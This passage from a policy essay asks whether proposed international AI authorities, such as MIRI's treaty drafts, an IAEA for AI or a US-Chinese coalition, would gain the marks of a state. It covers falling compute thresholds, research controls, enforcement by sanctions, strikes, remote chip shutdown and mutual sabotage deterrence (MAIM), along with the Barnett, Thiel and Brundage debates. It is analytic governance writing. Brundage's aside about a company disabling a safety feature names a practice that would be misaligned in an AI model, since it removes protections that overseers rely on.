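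| Scientists' containment body | Containment and security incidents | Not specified | None proposed | Not specified | Not specified |
| International Artificial Intelligence Agency | AI in general | None proposed | None proposed | Not specified | Voluntary coalition at first |
| International AI Organization | Civilian AI | No: states give its standards force | None: members apply trade penalties | Not specified | Possible, at a cost in trade |
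| IAEA for AI, if it copied the IAEA | AI and chips | No | None | No | Yes, with notice |
| International Superintelligence Agency | Advanced AI, chips and related research | In part: Council can change limits, but any party can block an amendment | None: members may use theirs | No: members contribute | Yes, but the ban still applies |
| US-Chinese coalition | Advanced AI, chips and related research | Yes, if both Council members agree | No troops, but possibly remote control of chips | No: Council members contribute | Yes, but the ban still applies |

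None of the proposed authorities would have unlimited subject matter or the power to tax. The two plans to halt superintelligence come closer to statehood in their rules on who has the final say and how members can leave. Even so, the power to redefine a forbidden training run is much narrower than the power to rewrite a country's criminal law. The US-Chinese coalition has the fewest formal barriers to moving from the first power to the second, because its Council could amend the coalition's purposes.

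### The case against a global regulator

The US government rejects global governance of AI in terms broad enough to cover most of these bodies. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, offered other countries "innovation sovereignty" instead, meaning the ability to contribute to new breakthroughs in partnership with other free-market economies (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026).

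Kratsios returned to the Security Council on 23 September 2026, two days after the Finnish-Norwegian call. He again rejected any "globalist scheme of control", this time of "superintelligence", which President Trump had proposed the day before as a new name for all AI. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports that he argued a prosperous future depends on sovereign nations, responsible companies and free people, not on "a global regulator". He accepted international dialogue but said it "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance", according to Anews' *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence* (2026).

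One of his reasons is that Americans' elected representatives should make the rules for Americans, and other countries should do the same for their own people. A treaty would not necessarily violate this principle, since elected governments can choose to join one. The objection is stronger against an authority that can tighten its rules after countries join. Under MIRI's draft treaty, six governments, none of them the United States, could decide what an American company may train. The objection has little force against a registry of incidents. National laws also cannot reassure one government about what another is training in secret, which is the problem inspection is supposed to solve.

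Washington also has a competitive reason to oppose a binding limit. Trump told the General Assembly that the United States led China "by a lot" and that whoever won the race in superintelligence would win overall. A binding limit would reduce that lead, as Scher and colleagues admit of their own plan.

China has taken a different position in public. It does not oppose international oversight within the UN, according to *Are global controls needed for AI?* (The Irish Times, 2026). *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with Xi Jinping's stance. In 2025 China proposed its own world AI cooperation organisation. But endorsing oversight is much easier for a government than admitting foreign inspectors to its data centres.

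Free-market critics object to more than the loss of national control. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank in Washington, argued in 2023 that a worldwide regulatory authority for AI would be unwise and unlikely to work, and he preferred more flexible international cooperation. A related argument is that separate national rules allow comparison. If one country regulates badly, its neighbours can see the results and its developers can move. Under a mistaken global rule, there would be no other country to compare with or move to. That is a good reason to keep a global authority's rules few, but it is weaker where one country's mistake could harm all the others, as the scientists who signed the October letter fear.

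The investor Peter Thiel has made the charge of world government most directly. In a June 2025 interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, he said that people's default answer to existential risks is one-world government, and he imagined one that controlled all computers and logged every keystroke to stop anyone from programming a dangerous AI. Even the MIRI texts propose far less control than this, since they leave ordinary computers alone. But Scher and colleagues warn that if training methods kept improving at their historical rate, consumer computers would eventually be able to train dangerous AI, and monitoring data centres would no longer be enough.

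## Does controlling a general-purpose technology widen the mandate?

Thiel's fear of a government that logs every keystroke has more to do with the technology than with ambitious officials. AI is, on many accounts, a general-purpose technology, which people use across most of the economy. Srivastava and Bullock (2024), in *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, liken frontier AI to electricity rather than to a particular tool or weapon. They describe governments using AI in weapons, to check American health insurance claims for fraud and to advise judges, and companies using it to trade shares and run warehouses. In 2022, US federal agencies reported about 1,200 uses or possible uses of AI.

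Critics of an AI authority can build an argument on this:

1. Dangerous and harmless AI run on the same chips and come from the same methods, so an authority must look at a great deal of harmless work to find the dangerous kind.
2. If the rules cover only one ingredient, such as chips, developers will learn to use less of it, and the authority will have to control other ingredients too.
3. As AI spreads, whoever decides what it may do also decides much of what hospitals, banks and armies may do.
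4. The authority therefore ends up with nearly unlimited subject matter, one of the five marks of statehood, although its treaty mentions only AI.

The third step is the weakest, because an authority can control how companies make a technology without controlling what people do with it. For example, the IAEA accounts for the uranium in a power station's fuel but does not control who buys the electricity.

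The argument also treats three routes to a wider mandate as one. The limit on compute might have to fall until it covers ordinary computers. Controls might spread from chips to research and researchers. Governments might also press the authority to rule on how people use AI and who shares in its benefits. These pressures have different causes, and a treaty could withstand one but not another.

### The falling threshold

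Because training keeps getting more efficient, developers can train more capable models each year without exceeding a fixed FLOP limit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that the amount of monitored compute "needs to expand (or begin large)" for inspectors to detect training to a given level of capability.

A worked example shows how fast this could happen. Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in both MIRI texts, and a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40 per cent of an H100's peak speed. One chip working alone would reach the limit in

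10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁹ seconds, or about 79 years.

Now suppose the authority wants to stop anyone from ever matching the best model that 10²⁴ FLOP could train when the treaty began. If the compute needed for such a model falls by a factor of *r* each year, after five years the authority must divide its limit by *r*⁵.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Limit after five years | Time for one chip to reach it |
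|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁴ FLOP | 79 years |
| 3 times | 4 × 10²¹ FLOP | 119 days |
| 6 times | 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 4 days |
| 16 times | About 10¹⁸ FLOP | 40 minutes |

Even at the slowest of the three rates, the ban would come to cover training runs that both MIRI texts now allow without approval.

The rate of 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*. In that paper, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) studied more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of 2.8 each year. Their confidence interval for the halving time runs from 5 to 14 months. After five years of progress at the 14-month rate, the single chip would still need about four years.

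The rate of 6 comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who used results from 38 standard tests to place 179 models on one scale of capability. They assume that

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*,

where *C* is a model's capability, *F* is its training compute, *k* measures how much extra compute helps and *b* measures the quality of the algorithms. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of e^(Δ*b*/*k*). Their central values are 0.297 for Δ*b* and 0.168 for *k*, which gives about 6. But they could estimate *k* from only three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, and the resulting range is 1 to 50. A rate of 1 would mean that the threshold never had to move, while a rate of 50 would cut the single chip's time to eight seconds.

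The rate of 16 comes from a MIRI researcher's post of December 2025, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. It measures how much less compute later models need each year to match an earlier model's score, which is the rate that matters to an authority trying to hold capability fixed. For models released from 2023 to 2025, the rate was 16 or about 60, depending on how the researcher averaged the results. The researcher's forecast for the following year was 20, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200. The rates at individual levels of capability ranged from 2 to 30,000, and one commenter thought this spread suggested the method was unreliable. The commenter also suspected that developers had tuned newer models to the tests, but agreed that 3 was too low for this kind of progress.

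The example assumes that chips get no faster, that a single chip has enough memory for the job, and that progress continues at the same rate for five years. The first assumption makes the authority's task look easier than it would be. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach the limit, which also implies a chip about two and a half times as fast as the one in the example.

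A more doubtful assumption is that new methods help small training runs as much as large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that the total gain from better algorithms might be only about 20-fold for models trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI newsletter post that gives its author's own views, reports that a simple extrapolation from the same experiments gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold at 10²³ FLOP. The author warns that this extrapolation spans five orders of magnitude. Still, if small runs gain so much less, a run of 10¹⁸ FLOP probably could not match a model that once took 10²⁴. The 40-minute figure is therefore not a realistic forecast, though the 119-day one might be.

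The post's author guesses the true rate is about 10 a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50, and suspects much of the gain comes from better data. Some of that data comes from larger models. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a bigger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the original's capabilities with about 3 per cent of its training compute. A ban on large training runs would leave developers with no new large models to imitate, so efficiency might improve more slowly under a treaty than it has without one.

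### Must the limit follow capability down?

An authority could instead leave its limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, or even raise it, and cover only the largest systems. The case for this is that the first developers to reach a new level of capability meet dangers nobody has seen before. By the time a small company can reach the same level, others have had some years to study it and prepare defences.

The drawback of a fixed limit is that models under it would keep improving. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2025 that better algorithms alone would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year at constant compute, compared with 0.55 units a year for the best models in recent years. A fixed limit would therefore roughly halve the pace of progress. That might satisfy governments that want time to adapt, but not MIRI, whose researchers think that superintelligence would be fatal however little compute was used to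 build it. Whether the threshold has to fall over time thus depends on the treaty's purpose.

The concentration of chip production also helps the authority. Almost all advanced AI chips come from a few factories, most of them run by the Taiwanese company TSMC, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Scher and colleagues rely on this concentration, because an authority that counts chips as they leave the factory has less need to search for them later. But they warn that production may become less concentrated over time. Counting chips also helps only while dangerous training takes many of them, because if one were enough, the authority would have to account for every chip it had missed.

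### Bostrom's black ball

If dangerous training became that cheap, governments would have to decide how closely to watch everyone. Bostrom considered this kind of problem in a 2019 paper on his vulnerable world hypothesis. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, in which a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. He states the hypothesis in Aeon's *None of our technologies has managed to destroy humanity yet* as the claim that there is some level of technology at which civilisation will almost certainly be destroyed unless it has extraordinary preventive policing, global governance or both. He regards the hypothesis as an open question.

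One example in Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and batteries. Even if only one person in a million were determined to destroy a city, that would be about 8,000 people today. Punishment would not deter them and nobody could take the materials out of circulation, so the state would have to catch these people while they were still preparing.

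Bostrom imagines a system in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones around the neck, software analyses the recordings, and officers step in when it flags something suspicious. He calculates that at $140 per person per year, this would cost less than 1 per cent of the world's income. A country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger all the others, so a global institution might have to compel it to do so.

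He acknowledges that such surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, it could be "game over for political progress". He does not say whether the benefits would outweigh these dangers, but he says the governance his argument supports could be narrow, because it would only need to prevent catastrophes and not make states cooperate on everything else. His own example makes that hard to believe, because he counts help with ordinary crime among the benefits of the tags, and a government that already had the recordings would find it difficult to ignore other offences.

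AI does not yet fit this picture, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. The hypothesis matters to an AI authority only if the threshold falls a long way and society finds no other defence.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that drastic measures to control superintelligence would make matters much worse. They recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risk. That would include better cybersecurity and better screening for biological threats, so that society could withstand misuse of AI by whoever has it. Non-proliferation instead means trying to limit who has it. They also claim that non-proliferation concentrates power and creates single points of failure, according to *Artificial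 Intelligence*, a BasisPoint Insight column about their work.

The claim about power is convincing for a licensing system. If only three companies had permission to build advanced models, those companies and the body that licensed them would gain power, and a flaw in one model would affect every product built on it. The claim applies less well to a ban that covers everyone, because no company would gain an advantage, although the authority would still gain power.

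*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a follow-up from the Knight First Amendment Institute, calls non-proliferation brittle because "it relies on a single chokepoint". The falling threshold is a good example. The paper also warns that governments that neglect resilience may later have to take more onerous and less effective measures. Resilience can slow the growth of an authority's mandate, because a government that can cope with a capability has less reason to forbid it. However, relying on resilience assumes that society would survive the failures it learns from, which MIRI and Bostrom doubt.

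### From chips to research and people

An authority could try to stop the efficiency gains themselves to avoid having to regulate ever smaller computers. Both MIRI texts propose doing this by restricting research. Because such gains come from people's ideas, the authority would have to monitor what scientists are working on, and its inspections would extend from a limited number of data centres to universities, companies and people's careers.

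An authority would also find it hard to know in advance which research to restrict. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72 per cent of the gains it measured at 2023 levels of compute to the switch from an older kind of neural network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Google researchers introduced the transformer in a 2017 paper about machine translation, so an authority would have had to review translation research to prevent this gain. But if a few discoveries account for most of the progress, an authority could leave most research alone, provided it could recognise those discoveries in time.

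Inspectors would also learn things unrelated to the treaty. In a 2023 article, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe examined 24 technologies that states have used for weapons, from firearms to satellites, and asked how the nature of each affected arms control. They looked at how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. A treaty requires close inspection when the uses look alike, and that inspection exposes other secrets when the technology is widely used.

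They found that arms control did worst where both conditions held. Their examples are cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and spacecraft since about 1970. The only agreement in this group, the Biological Weapons Convention, has serious problems with verification. The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons. The Soviet side wanted the treaty to cover the American Space Shuttle, which could approach a satellite to repair or wreck it. Inspections could in principle have settled such doubts, but the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that they might reveal too much about other military and civilian activities in space. Civilian and military nuclear plants also look alike, but few other activities depend on them, so an inspector at an enrichment plant learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft.

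Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be among the hardest cases. Their evidence is indirect, because they left out technologies that only support weapons, such as microprocessors and electricity, and AI often plays that role. Their finding also only partly supports critics of an AI authority. It supports the claim that inspectors of AI would see a great deal, but it suggests that governments would therefore refuse to admit them. The authority would then be too weak to do its job, as the IAEA has been in Iran. Methods that confirm what a chip is doing without revealing its data might make governments more willing to admit inspectors, and would also limit what the inspectors learn.

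### Uses and benefits

Governments may also want the authority to do more than prevent danger. The NPT promised its members help with peaceful nuclear technology in return for accepting inspections. Scher and colleagues similarly suggest that access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses could persuade reluctant countries to join. Someone would then have to decide how much computing power each country received and which uses to permit.

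They also point out that people who do not fear superintelligence might still support a halt because they fear mass unemployment, war or misuse. This would make a coalition easier to build, but it would give the authority supporters with wider aims. A trade union that had backed the halt to protect jobs might then ask for rules on which jobs AI could do, which would be an example of what Haas called spillover.

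But several technologies used across the economy have global bodies whose mandates remain narrow. The International Civil Aviation Organization, which governments agreed to create in 1944, sets safety standards for airlines and airports, and national regulators enforce them. At the founding conference, governments could not agree to give an international body control over routes and fares, so they mostly settled these in agreements between pairs of countries. The organisation has since taken up hijacking and carbon emissions, but only as they concern aviation.

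The International Telecommunication Union began with the telegraph in 1865 and now coordinates radio frequencies and satellite orbits. Hardly any business could operate without telecommunications, yet the union does not regulate business in general. At a conference in Dubai in 2012, some governments tried to extend its rules to parts of the internet. Eighty-nine countries signed the revised regulations, but 55 others, including the United States and Britain, did not, and the new text does not bind countries that reject it. The nearest thing to a global authority for electricity is the International Electrotechnical Commission, which has published voluntary standards since it was founded in 1906.

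The aviation and telecommunications bodies are good precedents for an AI standards body or a registry of incidents. They are weaker precedents for a body that would ban dangerous systems, because they mainly help countries do things they already want to do. Both also leave military activities largely alone, whereas a treaty to prevent superintelligence would have to cover armed forces. They do show that a technology can spread into every industry without its regulator's mandate expanding to cover those industries.

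### Which route is hardest to close?

Governments can resist the pressure to regulate uses and share benefits more easily than other pressures to widen the mandate. An authority can limit training without ruling on how banks or hospitals use AI, and members can refuse proposed new tasks, as they did in Dubai.

The falling threshold is the strongest of the three routes to a wider mandate, because it needs neither ambitious staff nor a change in the treaty's purpose. An authority charged with preventing anyone from having a capability must regulate smaller computers once they can provide it, or fail at its task. Controls on research are largely a response to the same problem. The better they work, the less the threshold has to fall. An authority can therefore monitor scientists more closely so that it can monitor computers less, but it will probably have to do at least one.

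Neither kind of control would give the authority an army, taxes or the final say over its own powers. It would still deal with one subject, but it would have access to many more places. An authority that could look inside every computer would also hold information about companies, ministries and political parties, which it could use for purposes its treaty never mentioned.

The pressure could arrive early. Both MIRI texts let people keep clusters of up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. At the speed in the example, 16 chips would at first need about five years to train a model at the limit. If efficiency tripled each year, after two years they could match that model in less than seven months. If it grew sixfold each year, they could do so in about 50 days. These runs would still use more than 10²² FLOP, so the doubts about very small runs apply to them much less. Negotiators would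 therefore have to decide before signing whether their treaty was meant to control the largest systems or prevent a particular capability, because within a few years the two aims would require very different inspections.

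## How much force would enforcement need, and who would hold it?

A limit on AI training achieves little unless something happens to a government or company that breaks it. Enforcement involves four functions, which need not belong to the same body:

1. Detecting a possible breach
2. Ruling on whether it is one
3. Ordering a response
4. Carrying out the response

States perform all four functions for their own laws, through police, courts and ministries, while international arrangements usually divide them. The IAEA, for example, detects breaches and rules on them but leaves the other two to the Security Council and member states. An authority could therefore detect breaches, rule on them and even order responses without acquiring its own means of force, the third mark of a state.

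Deciding whether a state has breached a treaty is partly a political judgment. During the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington asked for seven, according to an essay in War on the Rocks. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but no expert had calculated either number from this limitation. Each government was deciding how much doubt it would accept. They never agreed, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. Whoever decides how much doubt is acceptable about a data centre will strongly influence whether anyone uses force against it.

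### Which responses need the authority's own means?

The mildest response to a violation is publicity, which requires only that the authority have the right to publish its findings. Uppsala University (2026) reports that using cluster bombs began to harm users' reputations because of the Oslo process, which led to a 2008 treaty against the weapons. But the United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, and Russia and Ukraine have used cluster bombs since 2022. A government that thought it was about to win a race to superintelligence would probably care even less about its reputation.

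An authority can also withdraw benefits it controls, such as votes, technical help or certificates. This requires no army, but the penalty is only as large as the benefit. The OPCW suspended Syria's voting rights, and Russia lost its seat on the organisation's Executive Council in 2023. Neither penalty did much harm to a government at war. The United States and China have their own chips, models and researchers, so an AI authority would have little to withhold from them.

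Cutting off the supply of chips would hurt more, and the governments of Taiwan, the Netherlands and the United States can already do it. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) relies on this. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for such a ban, wants the treaty's members to use export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation against anyone who tries to build superintelligence. He does not propose an international force.

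A single government can quickly restrict access to AI models. In June 2026 the United States used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, and the company disabled both, as Miotti recounts. Hardware controls have been less decisive. Within a year of tighter US controls on advanced chips, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*. Those chips were several years behind the best, so the controls may still have slowed China down.

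A cut-off also leaves a country with the chips it already owns. To disable them, an authority would need something like the remote off switch that Scher and colleagues suggest. Remote shutdown is the only response short of military action for which an authority might hold powerful means of its own.

Broader sanctions depend entirely on states, since an authority has no ports or banks to close. In *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, Wasil (2024) credits sanctions with starting the negotiations that led to the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted extensive inspections. But the United States withdrew from the deal in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions, which weakened the agreement. Sanctions would also be harder to use against the United States or China, because either could veto them in the Security Council and both trade with nearly everyone.

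The most extreme response is military action. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, defends limited strikes on a country that defies a ban on superintelligence, and even war if that country escalates. It cites the American strike on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent. The strike shows that a powerful state can destroy buildings without an international army, but inspectors lost track of Iran's uranium afterwards. Iran also had no nuclear weapons, whereas an attack on a data centre in the United States or China could start a nuclear war, whether the attacker was a rival state or an international force of the kind Schelling examined.

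An authority can therefore rely on its members for most of the force it needs, if they are willing to act. Its own army would help mainly against countries its members could already coerce.

### Barnett's argument about an indefinite pause

In September 2023 Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted an online debate about pausing AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, the participants all thought AI was dangerous but disagreed about what a pause meant and whether one was possible. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (Barnett, 2023), by an AI forecaster, argued that restrictions with no fixed end date that delayed the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years would need something close to a world government. Barnett put the chance of such restrictions at between 10 and 50 per cent.

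His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A country that broke the pause could become enormously rich, perhaps richer within a decade than the rest of the world combined.
2. Separate governments fail to resist much smaller temptations. They have tried repeatedly to get rid of tax havens, which survive because the havens profit.
3. A lasting pause would therefore require very strong global coordination, probably a world government, and perhaps war against countries that refused to join.
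4. Training advanced AI will eventually become so cheap that people all over the world could do it.
5. Much of the progress in algorithms comes from small experiments and published ideas, so stopping it would mean policing what people normally consider free speech.
6. Plausibly, then, only a global police state could maintain a pause for more than a few decades.

To support the claim about cost, Barnett estimated that about 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which both MIRI texts would ban training, might eventually be enough to train human-level AI. He based this on the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of the human brain's computing power. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, it performs 10²⁴ in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. In 2023 that much computing cost around $1 million.

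He also argued that a ban on hardware would not keep prices high for long. The price of computing has historically halved every two to three years. If a ban raised prices by 1,000 per cent, to eleven times their original level, they would return to that level after log₂ 11 ≈ 3.5 halvings, or 7 to 10 years. One commenter replied that such high prices would destroy much of the market, and with it the profits that pay for better chips.

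Barnett called his conclusion uncertain and did not accuse pause supporters of wanting a police state. He said he would prefer a police state to a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, but he thought the evidence for such a catastrophe was too weak. Nora Belrose, who also took part in the debate, wrote in *AI pause will likely backfire* (Belrose, 2023) that enforcing a global pause would unacceptably increase the risk of permanent tyranny.

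### Replies from the same debate

In *What's in a Pause?* (Manheim, 2023), the policy researcher David Manheim proposed a different kind of moratorium. Every country would pass a law that, from 2025, would ban models larger than GPT-4 unless an international regulator had reviewed them. The regulator could reject applications, while national governments would monitor developers and enforce the law. Each ban would have no end date, but the regulator could relax it as experts became confident that a type of system was safe.

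Under this plan, an international body makes the decisions and states supply the police. That weakens the link between cheap AI and world government, because willing governments could each watch their own people. The policing might still be oppressive, but there would be many police forces instead of one. The plan does not cover a government that refuses to pass the law. Manheim himself thought that nobody could yet monitor an immediate pause, let alone enforce one. In *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI also thought the pause should rest on a multilateral agreement, and he wanted the pause to be long.

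Another commenter thought global totalitarianism extremely unlikely, because countries would rather abandon a pause than submit to it. If so, Barnett's premises suggest that a treaty would more likely fail than lead to tyranny. He had allowed for this, saying that one could take his argument to show either that an indefinite pause was infeasible or that it would be very harmful. The difference matters for an AI authority, because a treaty that collapsed might waste years but wouldn't create a world state.

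In October 2023 Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, replied with historical cases in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (Heninger, 2023). American regulation made nuclear power so expensive that no reactor begun after 1978 entered service until 2023. Scientists could edit human embryos, but almost none have brought an edited embryo to birth, and the Chinese researcher who did went to prison. Both technologies were held back without a world government. Heninger argued that innovation usually depends on a few clusters of skilled people and does not simply move abroad when regulation destroys them. He also expected algorithms to improve more slowly under a long pause because money and talent would go elsewhere.

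Heninger's cases show that ordinary law can hold back a profitable technology for about 50 years. They are less reassuring for a technology that promises military dominance. Heninger acknowledged that the Soviet Union kept developing biological weapons after signing a treaty against them. He also argued that policymakers could not distinguish the economic promises of AI from the hype around other technologies. That is harder to believe now that President Trump describes superintelligence as a race that decides everything.

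Separate states can coordinate against small defectors such as tax havens, but the strongest state can often negotiate its way out. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed, without a world government, on a minimum corporate tax of 15 per cent. In January 2026, however, they exempted American multinationals from much of it. On this evidence, the greatest obstacle to a pause would be the United States or China, and it is very hard to imagine a world government able to overcome either of them.

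### Thiel's argument about fear

Barnett thought a pause might require a world state, while Thiel worries that fear of catastrophe will persuade people to accept one. Thiel made this argument in his June 2025 interview with Douthat, in four lectures in San Francisco that autumn, and in further lectures in Rome in March 2026. He presents it as a theory of how the Antichrist, the final tyrant of Christian prophecy, could take power.

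In Thiel's account, new technologies make people afraid for their survival, and a leader wins support by talking constantly about existential risk and promising "peace and safety", a phrase from one of Paul's letters. Only a worldwide power could keep that promise, and nobody could escape that power. According to the *Washington Post*, he told his San Francisco audience that a modern Antichrist would be someone who wanted to stop science, and gave Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as examples. Thiel does not dismiss the dangers of technology, but he thinks people underrate the danger of tyranny by comparison.

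*The Guardian* reported in October 2025 that he pointed to tax treaties, financial surveillance and sanctions as evidence that the machinery already exists, and complained that it had become difficult to hide one's money. Barnett had cited the survival of tax havens as evidence that states cannot coordinate. They can't both be entirely right, though states may well have become good at tracking money without agreeing on how to tax it.

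In the interview, Douthat suggested in reply that a tyrant who exploited fear of technology might use the tools Thiel was building. Thiel co-founded Palantir, which sells data analysis software to armies and police forces, and he invests in AI. If Douthat is right, refusing to regulate AI would not rule out a world state and could make one easier to run.

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh gives a more general answer in *The case for global governance of AI* (2024). He argues that global governance need not mean a world government, since it can also consist of councils, agreements and specialised agencies, and that a world government need not be undemocratic. His arguments show that Thiel's conclusion does not follow automatically, but they do not settle who would compel a country that ignored the agreements. He replies to doubts about enforcement by citing existing cooperation on aviation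 and nuclear technology, where the strongest states keep their own forces.

Barnett recounts that after the Second World War, fear of atomic war led even Bertrand Russell, a philosopher famous for his pacifism, to favour threatening the Soviet Union with nuclear attack unless it accepted a world government. Thiel is right that fear can make thoughtful people accept drastic measures. But no government adopted Russell's plan, and the fear mostly strengthened national armies and intelligence services. This is only a partial test, but if AI frightens people as much, stronger national governments seem likelier than a world state.

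### Brundage's opposite worry

An inspectorate might also be too weak to matter. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, considered this in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, during the bombing of Iran in June 2025. He supports an inspectorate with access to the largest data centres and a reputation for neutrality. He observed that the real IAEA arguably had both access and credibility, and hardly anyone doubted its main findings about Iran, yet "bombs are still falling". Inspection alone could not settle what to do about a country that refused to follow the rules.

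He also described a "last mile" problem. Inspectors might keep track of the ten largest data centres but would struggle with the largest thousand. They might also miss a company's decision to turn off a safety feature that was slowing its automated research. Similarly, the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether Iran's government had decided to build a bomb, although both knew a great deal about its enrichment plants.

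Wasil is more specific than Brundage about who fills the gap. He concludes from the histories of the IAEA and the OPCW that enforcement often depends on what individual countries, especially the superpowers, want.

How much this matters depends on what nuclear experts call breakout time, the period between a decision to build a weapon and its completion. The 2015 nuclear deal aimed to keep Iran about a year from a bomb, to give diplomats time to respond. Brundage thinks the equivalent for AI could be months, but that some dangerous changes might take only hours or minutes. A council can debate and impose sanctions within a year, but the only useful responses within hours are those prepared in advance, such as a cyberattack or a remote off switch. Short breakout times are therefore the best reason to give an authority its own means of coercion, but they also leave the least time to stop it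 from misusing that power.

Inspection can still be useful without an enforcer. Uppsala University found that the most durable verification systems arose when adversaries had everything to lose from undetected cheating and no other way to discover it. Each side could then use what it learned to decide whether to keep its own promises.

### Restraint without a ruler

In *Bounding Power* (2007), Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, argued that people are insecure both under anarchy, where nothing restrains their neighbours, and under hierarchy, where nothing restrains their ruler. More destructive weapons make anarchy more dangerous, but a world state that held those weapons would be dangerous too. His alternative is "negarchy", an order in which the members bind one another so that none can dominate.

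Deudney's main example is the United States before the Civil War, which had a common government but left much military power with the states. James Madison calculated in 1788 that a federal army could have at most 25,000 to 30,000 men, while the state militias would have nearly half a million. The example is imperfect for an AI treaty because the federal government could tax and make binding law, and because the arrangement ended in civil war.

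Arms control between the superpowers is a closer model. In a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. They destroyed 2,692 of them and inspected each other's bases. For 13 years, each could keep up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's missile factories. No international agency took part. The two countries had a joint commission to discuss disputes but no judge to decide them, so the United States decided for itself that Russia had built a banned missile, and withdrew in 2019.

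A similar agreement between the United States and China could place each country's inspectors at the other's largest data centres, much as Scher and colleagues propose. Both governments would detect and judge breaches, and the main penalty would be that the other side stopped complying. Neither would have to trust an international army. But if one side could gain a decisive lead before the other noticed, the other would resume competing too late.

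Deterrence could fill some of that gap. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, in which states threaten to sabotage any rival project that might let its owner dominate the others. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* examines the case in which the United States and China each deter the other. Its conditions for success include a clear red line, a credible ability and will to act, and a threat that outweighs the gain from cheating. A clear red line is difficult to draw for AI because a dangerous training run looks much like a harmless one. Reciprocal inspections would help, so deterrence and inspections may work better together.

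Two powers that restrain each other may still act without restraint towards other countries. This is also a weakness of the US-Chinese coalition. Deudney's principle would require other countries to have some check on the pair, such as votes on the coalition's Council or control over part of the chip supply.

### Which arrangements would give the authority its own force?

Forces on loan do not count towards statehood if the lender can refuse to send them. By that test, most arrangements leave force with governments:

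| Enforcement arrangement | Who holds the means | Third mark of a state? |
|---|---|---|
| Authority inspects, members impose export controls and sanctions | Governments that control chips, trade and finance | No |
| Security Council orders the response | Member states, subject to five vetoes | No |
| United States and China inspect and deter each other | Those two governments | No |
| Members attack illegal data centres on their own judgement | The few governments able to do so | No |
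| Authority commands troops that members can withdraw | The governments that lend them | No |
| Authority can disable chips without any government's consent | The authority, until engineers find a way around the switch | In part |
| Authority recruits and commands its own troops | The authority | Yes |

The off switch needs the most careful drafting, because negotiators might think of it as a verification tool. Once hospitals, banks and armies run on the affected chips, the threat to disable those chips could be as persuasive as a blockade, even though the switch injures nobody directly and so isn't force in Weber's sense. If using the switch requires approval from both the American and Chinese governments, they hold the power and the authority only operates the equipment. But if the authority's director can use it alone, no member can withhold it, and the authority has much of the third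 mark even without soldiers of its own.

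## What changes if the authority builds advanced AI itself?

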